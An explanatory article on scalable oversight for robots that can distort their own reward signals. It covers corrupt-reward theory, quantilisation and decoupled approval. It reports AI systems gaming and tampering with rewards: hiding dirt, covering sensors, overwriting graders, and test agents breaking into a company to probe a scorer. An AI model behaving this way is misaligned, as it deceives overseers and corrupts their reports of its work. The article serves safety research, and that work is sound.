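# Scalable oversight for embedded robots: checking reward signals that the robot itself can distort

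## Robots that carry their own reward signal, and why someone must check it

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error. The machine acts and receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation, and the best policy collects the most reward over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot earns positive reward for moving the mug towards the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

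An embedded robot is one whose sensors, reward computation and links to its supervisors are all part of the world it acts on. A cleaning robot's score, for example, comes from a camera on its own body, software on a nearby computer, and people who work in the rooms it cleans, and the robot's actions can affect all of these. In chess, by contrast, the rules determine the result, and no move can change the rules. The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that the learner cannot influence its feedback. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a gap in the theory, because real feedback is part of the same causally connected world as the learner.

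Suppose a company runs 1,000 such robots in office buildings. Each robot files 20 "task done" reports a day, so the company receives 20,000. Ten reviewers each check 200 reports a day, for a total of 2,000, or 10% of the reports. The learning algorithm uses all 20,000. For simplicity, a report counts as 1 when the robot's camera shows a clean room and as 0 when it shows dirt.

The company cares about the true reward, which is how well the robot did what its designers wanted. The algorithm receives the observed reward, which is just the number that arrives. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, connect the two with a formula:

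$$\hat{r} = C_s(\dot{r})$$

Here $\dot{r}$ is the true reward, $\hat{r}$ is the observed reward, and $C_s$ is the function that converts the true reward into the observed one when the robot is in situation $s$. In most situations $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In the paper's example of an exception, a house robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, where $C_s$ turns every true reward, even 0, into 1.

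Any difference between the true reward and the observed reward is corruption, whatever its cause. Ordinary noise is a milder problem, because errors that are too high as often as too low cancel out over many reports. The error in the shower doesn't cancel out, because the robot observes a reward of 1 there every time. Without some assumption about where the errors are, no algorithm can find them from the observed rewards alone.

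### The reward channel, link by link

The reward channel is the chain of steps that turns an outcome in the world, such as a clean floor, into a number in the training data, such as a 1. A sensor measures the world, a computation converts the measurement into a reward, and the result goes into a record that the algorithm reads. Often a human supervisor also confirms or supplies the number. Every step can produce a number that is too high.

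A robot can distort its reward signal by changing the room itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of an office-cleaning robot that might cover a mess with something it cannot see through. Every later step in producing the reward can then work perfectly and still yield a 1.

The sensor is the next possible point of failure. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, as Amodei and colleagues put it, or park with its camera against a wall. A program then turns the camera's images into a number. It may contain bugs, or it may classify a beige stain on a beige carpet as clean floor. Increasingly, a trained model does this scoring instead of hand-written rules, and it makes errors of its own.

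The system then has to store the number until the algorithm reads it. REALab, a simulated 3D world, stores the reward as the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the simulated agent can push. Pushing the block that moves with each new value causes an error that lasts until the next value arrives, while pushing the base block, from which the program measures, causes a permanent error. For the cleaning company, the equivalent would be a robot with write access to the log that stores its own reports.

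Finally, the robot can mislead its supervisor. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which people watched a simulated claw on a screen, from a single angle, and judged whether it had grasped an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it, and the researchers had to add visual cues for depth. A reviewer who judges 200 reports a day from the robot's own photographs is no better placed to spot a false success.

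### Sensor error, gaming and tampering

These failures call for different repairs, so it is worth keeping their names apart.

Gaming means scoring well on a badly specified reward while the reward channel stays intact. Suppose a designer notices that good cleaning goes along with heavy use of bleach, and so rewards the use of bleach. The robot in Amodei and colleagues' example then pours bleach down the drain. The bleach meter is working fine. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) puts the same fault into numbers with a house of three rooms. Let a clean attic be worth 1, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, and suppose the robot has time either for the kitchen or for the other two. The kitchen is worth 3 and the other two together 2.5. A designer who simplifies and counts rooms would score these options 1 and 2, and the robot would leave the kitchen dirty. In this house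 a simplified reward is open to such exploitation exactly when two sets of rooms $S_1$ and $S_2$ exist with

$$J_{\text{true}}(S_1) > J_{\text{true}}(S_2) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{proxy}}(S_1) < J_{\text{proxy}}(S_2),$$

where $J$ is the total reward for cleaning a set. Simplification as such does no harm. The damage starts when it reverses a ranking.

Tampering means changing the reward channel so that it reports more reward than the robot earned. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) classify tampering by where the change happens. Reward-function tampering alters the program that computes the reward, the program's output, or the human feedback that trains the program. Input tampering falsifies the information the program receives.

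They demonstrate both in a small grid world where an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area and receives

$$R = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal}).$$

The designers intend reward weights of $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks. But each weight sits on a floor tile, and its sign flips when the agent steps on that tile. The policy with the highest observed reward sets both weights to $+1$ and then brings in both rocks and diamonds. In the input version, the weights are out of reach, but one tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view. Here, the policy with the highest observed reward fills the view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal.

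Sensor error is corruption that the robot did not cause, such as a lens that clouds with age or a dirt detector that sticks at zero. Everitt and colleagues' 2019 definition of tampering excludes it, because the agent itself must influence the reward process.

The lines between gaming, tampering and plain faults are not always clear. Everitt and colleagues call input tampering a variety of gaming, one in which false input fools the reward function. Keeping it under tampering seems more useful in practice, since a better reward formula does not help when the lens is covered. Water in the shower robot's sensor sounds like a plain fault, but it counts as tampering under the 2019 definition because the robot's own action put the sensor under the water. Dirt hidden under a rug is harder to classify, though an inspector who lifts the rug will find it however it is classified. One can blame the formula,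 which asked only for no *visible* dirt, or one can say that the robot broke the link between the floor and the camera.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) gives a simulated robot a sensor malfunction modelled on real failures of motion sensors in legged robots. When the contact force exceeds 400 and the forward speed exceeds 3.5, in the simulator's units, the malfunction adds ten times the contact force to the reward. Each hard landing at speed therefore earns a bonus of more than 4,000 for behaviour the designers did not intend to reward.

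### A false report needs no intent

A robot can report "task done" for a dirty room without any wish to deceive, so the word "dishonest", in its everyday sense, may not apply. Simple arithmetic shows why.

Early in training, the robot's behaviour is partly random. Sometimes it scrubs, and sometimes it ends up with its camera against the wall. Suppose scrubbing gets the room clean eight times out of ten, for an average observed reward of 0.8, while facing the wall gives an observed reward of 1 every time. The algorithm then makes the robot face the wall more often, because it compares only observed rewards and doesn't use the true reward for facing the wall, which is 0.

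Amodei and colleagues write that, for the agent, such a flaw is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works". Dharna and colleagues make the same point about agents in the dungeon game NetHack, which learned to stay in the early levels and kill monsters for points instead of pursuing the game's goal. The agents had no way of knowing that this behaviour was unwanted. More capable systems may well arrive at the same behaviour by planning it. Everitt and colleagues (2019) leave open how much reasoning an agent needs to tamper with its reward, and remark that competence often comes before comprehension. Whether the agent planned the behaviour makes little difference to the company. For training purposes, a report is honest if its observed reward matches the true one.

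*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, treats reward hacking as a daily practical problem. Reward hacking is the usual umbrella term for gaming and tampering. The overview's examples include a robot that triggers a sensor without completing the task, and it recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward.

### Do trained systems go after their own scoring?

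Some software systems distort their own reward signals. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) synthesizes experiments on language models, including several in which the model in training could overwrite the program that graded it. In one of them, the small model Phi-4-mini ended with a hack rate of 99.9% but solved only 1.2% of problems on the first try. When researchers first trained six models on examples of which 1.2% contained hacking, two began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and the other four hacked little or not at all. Hacking succeeded most readily where legitimate reward was scarce.

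In July 2026, software agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, judged that the agents did this mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they could pass only by fooling the scorer. A cleaning robot is in a similar position when scrubbing can't remove a stain.

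Everitt and colleagues wrote in their tampering paper that agents at the time were mostly incapable of serious tampering. This is no longer true of software agents, but it may still be true of robots. A short search of the research literature found no documented case of a physical robot tampering with its reward channel, which is weak evidence that none exists. The published demonstrations, including REALab's blocks and the faulty motion sensors, run in simulation.

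The nearest case on hardware involves gaming the reward. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained drawer-opening policies in simulation against an automated judge of robot video, then ran them on a real arm. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy. The camera and judge both worked as built, but the judge gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer.

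### Where "scalable oversight" comes from

If the observed reward can be wrong at every link, someone has to compare it with the true one, and that takes time. The term scalable oversight comes from the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which uses it for cases where the designer knows how to evaluate the robot properly but can't do it often. The paper's ideal measure for an office robot is how happy the user would be after a few hours of looking at the result in detail. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so training relies on quicker checks, such as whether the user seems pleased or whether any dirt is visible. These checks miss a hidden mess that a detailed inspection would find.

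They proposed combining a few true evaluations with many that take less effort. As a first experiment, they suggested giving the reward on a random 10% of episodes to see whether a system could learn nearly as fast as it does with the reward on every episode. The company's ten reviewers also check 10% of reports, but the company's position is worse because each of the 18,000 unchecked reports includes a number that may be false, whereas the other 90% of episodes in the experiment show no reward at all.

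Scalable oversight covers two problems that are easily confused. First, a single robot's behaviour can be hard to judge. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that should throw out a stray candy wrapper but keep a stray phone, and the surest check is to ask people whether they have lost anything. Second, behaviour can be easy to judge, but there can be too much of it to check. When discussing human approval of risky actions, Amodei and colleagues worry that a learning system may act too often or too fast for people to check.

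Hiring more reviewers would increase the number of reports checked, but not the time spent on each. At the present pace, the company would need 100 reviewers to check all 20,000 reports, and each would have only 2.4 minutes per report in an eight-hour day. That is enough time to look at a photograph but not to visit the room. If a sound judgement takes two hours, the ten reviewers can check only 40 reports a day, or one in 500.

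## Why a robot's own reward record cannot reveal its errors

In general, the cleaning company cannot pick out the false reports among the 18,000 unchecked ones by analyzing them, however cleverly. Everitt and colleagues proved this in 2017, and the proof is short enough to go through step by step.

### The formal model

Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process (CRMDP), adds one part to the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning. At each time step the robot is in a state, meaning its whole situation, including where it stands, where its camera points and how much dirt lies on the floor. It takes an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. Every state has a true reward between 0 and 1. The added part is the corruption function $C_s$ described earlier, and a state $s$ is corrupt if $C_s$ changes its true reward, $\dot R(s)$.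 The robot's policy can use its whole record of past states, actions and observed rewards, but it has no access to $\dot R$ or $C$.

Regret measures how badly a policy does. It is the total true reward that the best possible policy would collect, minus the total that the robot's policy collects. Let a world $\mu$ be one particular combination of transitions, true rewards and corruption, and let $G_t(\mu, \pi)$ be the total true reward that policy $\pi$ can expect there over $t$ steps. Then

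$$\text{Reg}(\mu, \pi, t) = \max_{\pi'} G_t(\mu, \pi') - G_t(\mu, \pi).$$

If the best policy would earn 90 points in 100 steps and the robot earns 80, its regret is 10. The robot does not initially know which world it is in, so Everitt and colleagues judge a policy by its worst-case regret, which is its largest regret across the worlds in a given class $\mathcal{M}$.

### Every world has a mirror

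For any world, we can build a second one with exactly the same observed rewards by replacing each true reward $r$ with $1 - r$ and the corruption function $C_s$ with $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1 - x)$.

Suppose the cleaning robot's camera gives a reward of 1 for both a scrubbed floor and facing the wall, in two possible worlds. In the original world, the scrubbed floor is worth 1 and facing the wall is worth 0. In the mirror world, these values are swapped. Nobody would want a cleaning robot to face the wall instead of scrubbing, but the reward record doesn't show this because it is the same in both worlds.

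Because the observations are the same in both worlds, a policy acts the same way in both and passes through the same states. Each step that earns $r$ in one earns $1 - r$ in the other, so over 100 steps the two totals add up to 100. A policy that earns 80 in the original earns 20 in the mirror. The best and worst possible policies change places too:

| Total true reward over 100 steps | Original world | Mirror world |
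|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 90 | 100 |
| Worst possible policy | 0 | 10 |
| The robot's policy | 80 | 20 |
| The robot's regret | 10 | 80 |

The two regrets add up to 90, which is the gap between the best and the worst policy. They would still add up to 90 if the robot's policy earned 50 or 5 in the original world. So in at least one of the two worlds the regret is 45 or more. Applying this to the world with the widest gap gives the No Free Lunch theorem for corrupt rewards:

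$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, t) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\check\pi} \text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \check\pi, t).$$

Any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The theorem requires the class $\mathcal{M}$ to contain every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, because otherwise $\mathcal{M}$ might not contain the mirror world.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with their shower robot. The robot cannot determine from its reward record whether to distrust the shower and bake cakes instead, because the record is equally compatible with a world in which the cake reward is false and the owner wants the robot to stand in the shower.

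Hedging across possible reward functions doesn't solve the problem. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a related theorem about policies that minimise worst-case loss when the designer is unsure of the true reward. If the candidates include enough reward functions along with their inverses, every such policy loses at least half of the attainable value in the worst case. For example, if there are two states and each candidate rewards being in a different one, the best policy alternates between them and earns half the attainable reward under either candidate.

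### Two false readings are enough

The theorem arguably allows far too much corruption, since real sensors fail in only a few places and most of the record is sound. Everitt and colleagues therefore also considered assumptions that favour the robot. At most $q$ states are corrupt, and designers may have made some states safe, such as those in the laboratory. The robot can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state indefinitely. High rewards are common; for instance, at least half of the states outside the safe set have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

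They also gave the robot a better way of reasoning than that of an ordinary reinforcement learner, which maximises the observed reward. Their "CR agent" assigns a probability to each possible world, updates these probabilities as observations come in, and maximises the *true* reward it expects. It uses the observed reward only as evidence, so it gains nothing by corrupting the signal.

Theorem 16 of the paper shows that the agent can do almost as badly as possible. For example, the agent might visit ten spots with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, then settle on the one it calculates has the highest expected true reward, say the one with an observed reward of 1.0. In another possible world, that spot is really worth 0.1, the spot with an observed reward of 0.1 is really worth 1, and the other eight readings are correct. The agent's record is the same in that world, so it settles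 on the same spot and gets 0.9 less than the best spot would give at every step from then on.

Had its starting probabilities favoured the spot that reads 0.8, a different pair of false readings would have had much the same effect. The proof only needs the agent to end up with a single favourite, which happens for practically all starting probabilities. With $n$ states outside the safe set, the long-run regret per step is

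$$1 - \frac{1}{n},$$

which is 0.9 for ten states and 0.999 for a thousand. The ordinary learner does equally badly.

This is a worst case, and an agent whose starting probabilities matched reality could still do well on average. That is less reassuring when the false readings are where training leads the robot. Training moves it towards whatever gives the highest reading, including a false reading stuck at the maximum, whereas it would seldom settle on a false reading if these were scattered at random. In the shower example, the corrupt state is the one the robot favours.

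### Self-observing states

The CR agent fails because, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, it learns the reward of a state only by being in that state. Everitt and colleagues call this property self-observing. If the reward channel is corrupt in a state, the agent's only evidence about that state's reward is corrupt too. They call a corrupt state with an inflated reward "self-aggrandising" because no other observation contradicts it.

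A robot's reward data can leave the true rewards undetermined, even with a limit on how many readings are false. Suppose the robot reads a reward of 0 in room A and 1 in room B, and is guaranteed that at most one reading is false. The true rewards could be 0 and 1 if neither reading is false, 0 and 0 if B's is, or 1 and 1 if A's is. The guarantee excludes only the fourth combination, 1 and 0, which would take two errors. A second visit doesn't help, because in the model a corrupt state returns the same false number every time.

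Each of the company's 20,000 reports describes a room and comes from a robot standing in that room, looking through its own camera. Another month of reports would add 600,000 numbers of the same kind. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback as the remedy, which gives the robot information about a state other than the one it is in.

### Quantilisation as a fallback

When no outside evidence is available, a robot can limit the damage by optimising less hard. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method called quantilisation, in which the system chooses at random among the good options instead of taking the best one. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system told to win money on the stock market, which might cause a crash because its goal doesn't penalise one. Very harmful options like this may score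 highest but be rare among the options that score well, so a random choice is less likely to pick them.

The version by Everitt and colleagues visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least some threshold $\delta$, picks one of them at random and stays there. The guarantee takes two steps. If the list has $k$ states and at most $q$ are corrupt, the chance of picking a sound one is at least $1 - q/k$, and a sound one pays at least $\delta$. The assumption that high rewards are common then puts about $(1-\delta)|S|$ of all $|S|$ states on the list. A higher threshold therefore means better pay from a sound pick but a shorter list, on which the corrupt states weigh more. The best compromise is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}$, and it gives

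$$\text{regret per step} \;\le\; 1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2.$$

With one corrupt state in 1,000, the threshold is about 0.97, about 32 states pass it, and the regret is at most 0.06. This bound rises to 0.19 when 1% of states are corrupt and to 0.53 when 10% are.

The robot has to randomise over outcomes rather than actions. Suppose one door leads to a good room and 999 doors lead to the same corrupt room. A robot that picks a door at random almost always ends up in the corrupt room, while one that picks a room at random does so half the time. The usual ways of adding randomness to a learning algorithm randomise over actions, so they offer no comparable protection.

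Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles with a true reward of 0.1. They compared quantilisation with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, and with a softmax variant that picks actions at random but favours those with higher estimates. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

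| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantiliser, worst threshold | Quantiliser, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.504 | 0.621 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning had an *observed* reward of about 0.92 in all three settings, so its record looked excellent. With two or four goal tiles, the quantiliser did far better in true reward, but its results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.45. The best threshold also changed with the number of goals, from 0.2 with one goal to 0.8 with four, and would be hard to choose from the observed rewards alone.

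*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act on, compares quantilisation to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. It also objects that raising the risk level seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly all at once. For example, suppose a cleaning robot has 30 honest routines with average observed rewards between 0.8 and 0.95, and facing the wall gives 1. If the robot picks at random among the options that score at least 0.8, it chooses the wall one time in 31, but raising the threshold to 0.96 makes it choose the wall every time.

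Even at the safer setting, about 32 of the company's 1,000 robots would face a wall all day and file about 640 false reports, and the record wouldn't show which ones. A real robot also has to move to earn its reward, which weakens the guarantee. Everitt and colleagues have a general version for that case, but they call it impractical because it has to estimate the value of every possible policy.

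### What assumptions about the errors can do

The No Free Lunch theorem covers every conceivable corruption of the reward, but real hardware can't produce all of them. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since without any limit on the corruption the observed reward has no connection to the true one. They take it as a reason to state exactly how the two are related. Later researchers have done this, and under the right assumptions the record alone can be enough to reveal its errors.

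One such assumption is that the true reward changes gradually while false rewards stick out. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, require that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between the states:

$$|\dot R(x) - \dot R(y)| \le d(x, y).$$

Their algorithm ranks states by how badly their observed rewards break this rule, then marks them as corrupt one by one, starting with the worst, until the remaining states are consistent. In their small grid worlds, the true reward changes by at most 1 from tile to tile, so a corrupt tile that shows 11 next to a 6 is easy to find. A standard learner sought out the corrupt tiles and collected an observed reward of 73 but a true reward of 48. With the detection step, it collected a true reward of 64, the best possible, though it needed about twice as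 many episodes as a learner trained on the true reward.

A method like this could catch a robot that turns to the wall, because a floor doesn't go from filthy to spotless in one second. It would probably miss a robot that gradually pushes a rug over the dirt. Someone must also supply the distance $d$, and every corrupt state must break the rule more badly than any sound one.

Random corruption is also manageable. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2025) let an adversary replace each observed reward with any number, but only with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ below one half, independently each time. If the genuine reward for an action in a given state is always the same, uncorrupted observations are eventually in the majority and the median recovers that reward exactly. If genuine rewards are themselves noisy, an error proportional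 to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ remains, and no algorithm can remove it. They prove this by constructing two worlds whose observed rewards are indistinguishable, much as in the mirror argument. Their model covers a wireless link that garbles one report in ten, but not the wall, where every reading is false and the median is therefore false too.

Ordinary engineering rules out further errors. A log that the robot can't write to removes one possible source of error, and a camera tested on clean and dirty sample floors is unlikely to confuse the two. These measures are worth taking, but Theorem 16 limits what they achieve, since two false readings in unknown places were enough to ruin the CR agent. Nobody can confirm from the reward record that the measures worked or that the assumptions hold. Someone has to examine the floors to establish that rewards change smoothly, and the radio links to establish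 that errors are independent.

The problem is also harder for real robots than in the CRMDP, where the robot always perceives its own state correctly and the corruption function never changes. An embedded robot may be wrong about which room it is in, and its own actions may corrupt its reward in new ways. Everitt and colleagues list both issues as open questions.

### What a check has to add

A check helps only if its result would differ between two situations that produce the same record. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, illustrates this with a game with two buttons, one of which scores a point. A scorekeeper reports each result, truthfully for the first four rounds, and then the reports flip. Either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has started to report the opposite of every result, and the record is identical in both cases. Adding one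 line with the verified result of a later round shows which happened.

Whoever receives the check must also use it correctly. Nik Khah gave the game to language models that were about two years old and had them answer with one letter, without written reasoning. Given the verified line, a model with 72 billion parameters caught the lying scorekeeper every time, but it also called an honest scorekeeper a liar in 38% of cases in which nothing had changed. At that rate, a judge reviewing the company's 2,000 checked reports would reject about 760 of them even if every one were true. Newer models that can reason before they answer may well do better.

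In the game, one verified round is enough because, under its rules, a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round. A robot's reward channel doesn't follow that rule. The same camera can give a correct reading of the floor at nine o'clock and a wrong one at ten, when it faces the wall. A reviewer who walks into a room and looks at the floor has evidence that doesn't depend on the robot's camera, but only about that room. To conclude anything about the 18,000 unchecked reports, the company also needs a reason to believe that the checked rooms resemble the others, and the robots must not be able to influence which rooms are checked.

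## Feedback that the robot's current action cannot affect

In decoupled feedback, the reward a robot receives is based on something other than what it is currently doing, such as a different action or the state of a different room. A cleaning robot that faces the wall would therefore do much less damage to its training.

### Seeing each room from several places

In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues change one part of the CRMDP. A robot in state $s$ no longer observes the reward of $s$. Instead, it observes a pair

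$$\langle s', \hat R_s(s') \rangle,$$

where $s'$ is a state drawn at random and $\hat R_s(s')$ is the reward that $s'$ appears to have when the information reaches the robot in $s$. If the robot can't learn about $s'$ from $s$, the second entry is blank.

For example, an inspector for the cleaning company might visit room 3 and give it a 0, and the office might send this rating to a robot in room 7. Something in room 7 may garble the message so that it arrives as a 1, but the office can send it again when the robot is in room 8. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot would receive room 3's rating only while it was in room 3, so the office could not resend the rating when the robot was elsewhere.

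Several existing methods provide feedback that the robot's current action cannot affect. A robot that watches a skilled person at work learns about the states the person tries to reach, and a system that learns values from news stories and novels learns about situations it has never been in. Everitt and colleagues also include a form of scalable oversight in which a person occasionally carefully evaluates some situation.

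As in the earlier example, the robot observes a 0 for room A and a 1 for room B, and at most one room corrupts what the robot observes there. With decoupled feedback, the robot learns about both rooms from each room, and it gets the same answers in both.

| Possible true rewards (A, B) | Rooms that must be corrupt, ordinary feedback | Rooms that must be corrupt, decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
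| 0, 1 | none | none |
| 0, 0 | B | A and B |
| 1, 1 | A | A and B |
| 1, 0 | A and B | A and B |

As before, ordinary feedback rules out only the last row, while decoupled feedback rules out every row except the first. If room B were really worth 0, for example, the robot would have received a false 1 for it in both room A and room B, so both rooms would have to be corrupt.

The example works with two rooms because the two answers agree. If the robot had received a 1 for room B in one place and a 0 in the other, it could not have told which was true. Theorem 19 of the paper shows that the robot can learn the true reward of a state if it observes that state either from one safe state, where the designers have ruled out corruption, or from more than $2q$ states when at most $q$ are corrupt. The proof uses a majority vote. Among $2q + 1$ observations, at most $q$ are false, so at least $q +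 1$ are true, and the true ones all agree. The robot therefore needs three observations if at most one state is corrupt and five if at most two are.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the CR agent's regret per step falls to zero in the long run if it receives decoupled feedback that meets these conditions. With ordinary feedback, the same agent lost 0.9 per step in the worst case with ten states.

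The long run may be very long. To collect its votes, the robot must visit the right places and wait for the right messages, and the paper bounds the expected time by

$$4D\,|\mathcal A|^{2D}\,|\mathcal S|^3$$

steps, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states and $D$ is the expected travel time between the two states that are farthest apart. For ten states, four actions and a $D$ of five steps, this comes to about 21 billion. The bound assumes a robot that wanders at random, and a planned tour would be far quicker.

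A more serious restriction is that corruption must depend on where the robot is when it receives a message, and most places must deliver messages uncorrupted. This assumption fits a faulty receiver, but not an inspector who mistakes beige stains for clean carpet. His rating is wrong wherever the robot receives it, so a majority vote returns the same wrong rating. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their No Free Lunch theorem still applies without limits on corruption, and they suggest that mistakes by human evaluators need different assumptions.

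### Decoupled approval, line by line

An overseer who gives feedback about randomly drawn states also spends much of their time on situations the robot is seldom in. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) keeps the feedback on the robot's current state, but has the overseer evaluate an action chosen independently of the one the robot takes.

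The overseer gives approval, a rating $\delta(s,a)$ of action $a$ in state $s$ that already takes later consequences into account. A robot that goes to fetch a bucket gets credit for it immediately, although the floor is no cleaner yet. Because the rating covers the future, the learning algorithm only has to find the action with the highest rating now, which researchers call myopic optimisation.

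Let $\pi_\theta$ be the robot's policy, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside it. One round of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. The robot observes its state $s$.
2. It draws an action $a$ from the policy. It also draws a second action $k$, the query, from the same policy, independently of the first.
3. It executes $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$.
4. The overseer rates $k$. The rating passes through the reward channel, which $a$ may have corrupted, and arrives as $\tilde d = c(s', k, \delta(s,k))$.
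5. The algorithm updates the policy using only the query: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$.

In the last line, $\alpha$ sets the size of the step and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ is the direction that makes $k$ more likely. A high rating therefore makes the query more frequent but gives no credit to the executed action. If the robot always used its action as the query, so that $k = a$, this would be the standard algorithm.

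Suppose the robot is in a dirty room and draws "face the wall" as its action and "scrub" as its query. It turns to the wall, and the overseer rates how good scrubbing would have been. If facing the wall inflates that rating, the robot becomes more likely to scrub.

### Why a constant offset cancels

The guarantee rests on an assumption about tampering, namely that it adds the same amount to every rating, whatever the query:

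$$c(s', k, d) = d + c_{s'}.$$

The expected update then has two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb E[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

The second part splits into a product because the offset depends on the executed action, and the query is independent of that action. Its last factor is zero:

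$$\sum_k \pi(k \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s) = \sum_k \nabla \pi(k \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, so they can't all rise together. Adding the same offset to every query's rating therefore leaves the expected update the same as with honest ratings. This holds even if the overseer doesn't know that tampering is possible.

Suppose the robot can either clean or press a button that adds 10 to every rating. Cleaning deserves a 1 and pressing deserves a 0. The policy is at 50/50, so each of these four combinations is equally likely:

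| Executed action | Query | Honest rating of the query | Rating that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1 | 1 |
| Clean | Press | 0 | 0 |
| Press | Clean | 1 | 11 |
| Press | Press | 0 | 10 |

A standard algorithm uses only the first and last rows, because it rates the action the robot took. It receives 10 for pressing and 1 for cleaning, so it learns to press. If the robot presses the button half the time, the decoupled algorithm receives an average of $(1 + 11)/2 = 6$ for cleaning and $(0 + 10)/2 = 5$ for pressing. If the robot pressed it 90% of the time, the averages would be 10 and 9, so cleaning would still be ahead by 1.

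The same arithmetic gives the size of the update. Suppose the probability of cleaning rises with a single parameter $\theta$ along a logistic curve. When the two actions are equally likely, the gradient is $+0.5$ for cleaning and $-0.5$ for pressing. The average update is $+0.25$ with undistorted ratings and also with the decoupled algorithm. The standard algorithm's average update is $-2.25$, which moves the robot towards pressing.

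Uesato and colleagues simulated an abstract version of this case 100 times from random starting points. In 95 of the runs with the decoupled algorithm, the policy favoured the good action on more than 80% of steps. This happened in none of the runs with the non-decoupled version.

Drawing the query independently is not always enough when estimates combine ratings from many steps, as they do in the paper's version of Q-learning. Suppose the robot cleans 90% of the time for its first 100 steps and presses 90% of the time for the next 100. Most queries about cleaning then fall in the early period, when the offset averages 1, and most queries about pressing fall in the later one, when it averages 9. Over all 200 steps, the average rating is 2.8 for cleaning and 8.2 for pressing, so pressing looks better again.

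Weighting each update by the inverse of the query's probability makes the ten late queries about cleaning count as much as the 90 early ones, which restores the averages to 6 and 5. In the paper's simulations, Q-learning favoured the good action on more than 80% of steps in 98% of runs with this correction, compared with 15% of runs without it.

### Tests in REALab

Kumar and colleagues built REALab to test such algorithms in a setting where tampering is a physical act and feedback is stored in the movable blocks described earlier. The simulator places the other block relative to the base block's original position but measures the current distance between the two, so pushing the base block has a lasting effect.

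A program called the feedback provider plays the role of the overseer. It can also read meters that the agent cannot read directly, such as one that counts the apples collected so far.

Uesato and colleagues used a task called Unlock Door, in which the agent moves through a room of small apples worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple that is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. As the overseer, they used a neural network trained beforehand on the true rewards and not designed to penalise tampering. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

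| Algorithm | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
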